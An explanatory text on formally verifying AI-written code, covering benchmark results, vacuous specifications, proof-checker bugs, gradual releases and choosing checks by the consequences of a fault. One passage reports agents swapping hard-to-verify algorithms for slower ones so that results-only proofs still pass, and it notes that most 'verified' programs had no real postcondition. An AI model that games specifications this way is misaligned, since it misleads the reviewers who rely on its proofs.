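In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets them. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a language whose built-in verifier fills in many proof steps, and Verus does similar work for Rust. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof. Most tasks needed under 100 lines of code.

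Progress since then has been fast. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reported that its agent had verified 92.7% of the programs in an older Dafny benchmark. In *VeriContest* (May 2026), the best model proved only 13.82% of about a thousand short Rust programs correct in a single attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had a Lean proof for every one of those programs, written by Claude Opus 5.5. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Their agents could revise after each failed check instead of having a single attempt, so better models explain only part of the improvement.

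Larger programs are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on writing and verifying 43 small repositories. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 repositories. The hardest specifications were about global properties, such as whether an output accounts for every relevant input. Many of the unfinished ones depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. Newer models may well do better, but human provers had the same difficulty with Chord.

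The cost of a proof depends on the code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of Rust. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, that cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented servers. Claude ran for 2,153 hours, and people wrote 6,058 prompts, some of them to choose or reject a way of describing the system. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) recommends searching for counterexamples first, to avoid paying an agent to try to prove faulty code correct.

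### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. This Dafny method, adapted from an example by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the code because 0 is at least 0, but for the list 5, 3, 7 the code returns 0 instead of 7. A correct specification must require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

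When Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating verified code, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked things like whether the program finishes, but not whether its answer is right. Their own method requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11 to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

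The same problem occurs in real projects. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of the changes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed the benchmark's tests violated these specifications. When the agent was given a correct specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. A reviewer who accepts a proof therefore has to read the specification at least as carefully as they would have read the code.

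Ma and colleagues had to trust two steps as well as the specification. They translated each change and proved facts about the translation, not the Python code itself, and they replaced the functions the changed code calls with assumptions about what those functions do. They tested both steps extensively but couldn't prove them correct.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes its author's search for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In more than 105 million runs on generated inputs, the author's agent found no memory faults in the verified code. But it found a crash in the unverified code that reads archive headers, and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The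 post compares this with CompCert, a verified compiler in which an earlier study had found bugs only in the unverified parts.

Proof checkers have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a bug in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 to get a bogus proof accepted. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false proof that passed both Lean's own checker and a week-old version of an independent one, through two unrelated bugs. People had to construct these proofs carefully, so an honest author is far more likely to have a wrong specification than to trigger a checker bug by accident.

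A specification also leaves out whatever its author didn't model, which often includes speed, timing and what information outsiders can obtain. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. Every proof still succeeded because the specifications covered only results. Proof makes most sense for a small, stable piece of code that has a short specification and could cause serious harm if it failed.

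### Limiting the damage

The remaining measures are for faults that survive the earlier ones. A *runtime assertion* stops the program when a condition is false. Adding `assert show.booked <= show.seats` to the end of `book` turns some silent overbookings into visible errors. (Python ignores `assert` statements when it runs with the `-O` option, so an important check should raise an ordinary exception.) An assertion can catch only violations of a condition that somebody wrote down, and stopping isn't always safe. For example, a payment service that stops after subtracting the money causes another lost answer.

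In a *gradual release*, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the team returns to the old one if something goes wrong. The expected number of failures before that is

uses per day × share of users × failure probability × days until someone notices

Suppose the shop with a million payments a day releases a change to 1% of its customers, who make about 10,000 payments a day. A fault that affects one payment in 100 causes about 100 failures on the first day, so somebody will probably notice. The double charge affects one payment in 100,000, so it happens about once every ten days during the trial. A one-day trial therefore has about a 90% chance of showing nothing.

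If the shop chooses the customers at random, a trial also provides something close to a random sample of real use, which regression tests can't. A day of 10,000 payments with no observed failures would put the failure probability below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure, which is doubtful for a function like `save_order` that reports success after an error.

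Rollback also can't undo everything. Bursuc and colleagues mention the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to security software disrupted 8.5 million devices. Many could no longer start properly and needed repair by hand, so withdrawing the update didn't fix them. A data leak is worse because it can't be repaired even by hand.

### Choosing by consequence

| If a fault survives | Example | What to add to tests and a careful read |
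|---|---|---|
| People notice quickly and the team can undo it | A page shows dates in the wrong format | Gradual release and an easy way back |
| The results are wrong but correctable | A report has the wrong totals | Property-based tests, and a comparison with the old version or an independent source |
| The harm is silent and builds up | Customers pay twice | A design that prevents it, simulated failures, and a regular check of the results |
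| The harm is irreversible | A stranger reads private records | Very few places that can break the rule, and an exhaustive test or a proof against a specification that its owner has approved |

Suppose an agent adds a choice of date format to a settings page. If the change fails, users see an odd date or an error, and the team can restore the old page in minutes, so the tests, a look at the page and a gradual release are enough. The reviewer should still check what the page saves. If it writes back the whole user record, a fault could overwrite an email address or a privacy choice, and that part of the change belongs further down the table.

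Suppose the agent adds a rule that support staff may read a customer's invoices only while that customer has an open support ticket. A gradual release would help little, because people are unlikely to notice that a colleague has too much access, and a rollback can't undo the disclosure of invoices that staff have already read.

The rule itself is small, however. It depends on which of four roles the user has, whether the user owns the invoice, and whether a ticket is open, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. The person responsible for the policy can fill in the 16 expected answers without seeing the code. A test can then check them all, so a proof would add nothing for this function.

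The larger risk is code that never applies the rule, like the invoice page that checked only whether the visitor had logged in. The team can allow only one function to read the invoice table and have that function apply the rule every time. The reviewer then reads this function closely, including how it finds the owner and the open ticket, and confirms that the database rejects invoice queries from anywhere else. A test for each route can request another customer's invoice and check that the request is denied. If the policy later allows groups inside other groups, a table can no longer list every case, and it may be worth the effort to prove that no one outside the permitted groups can ever read an invoice.
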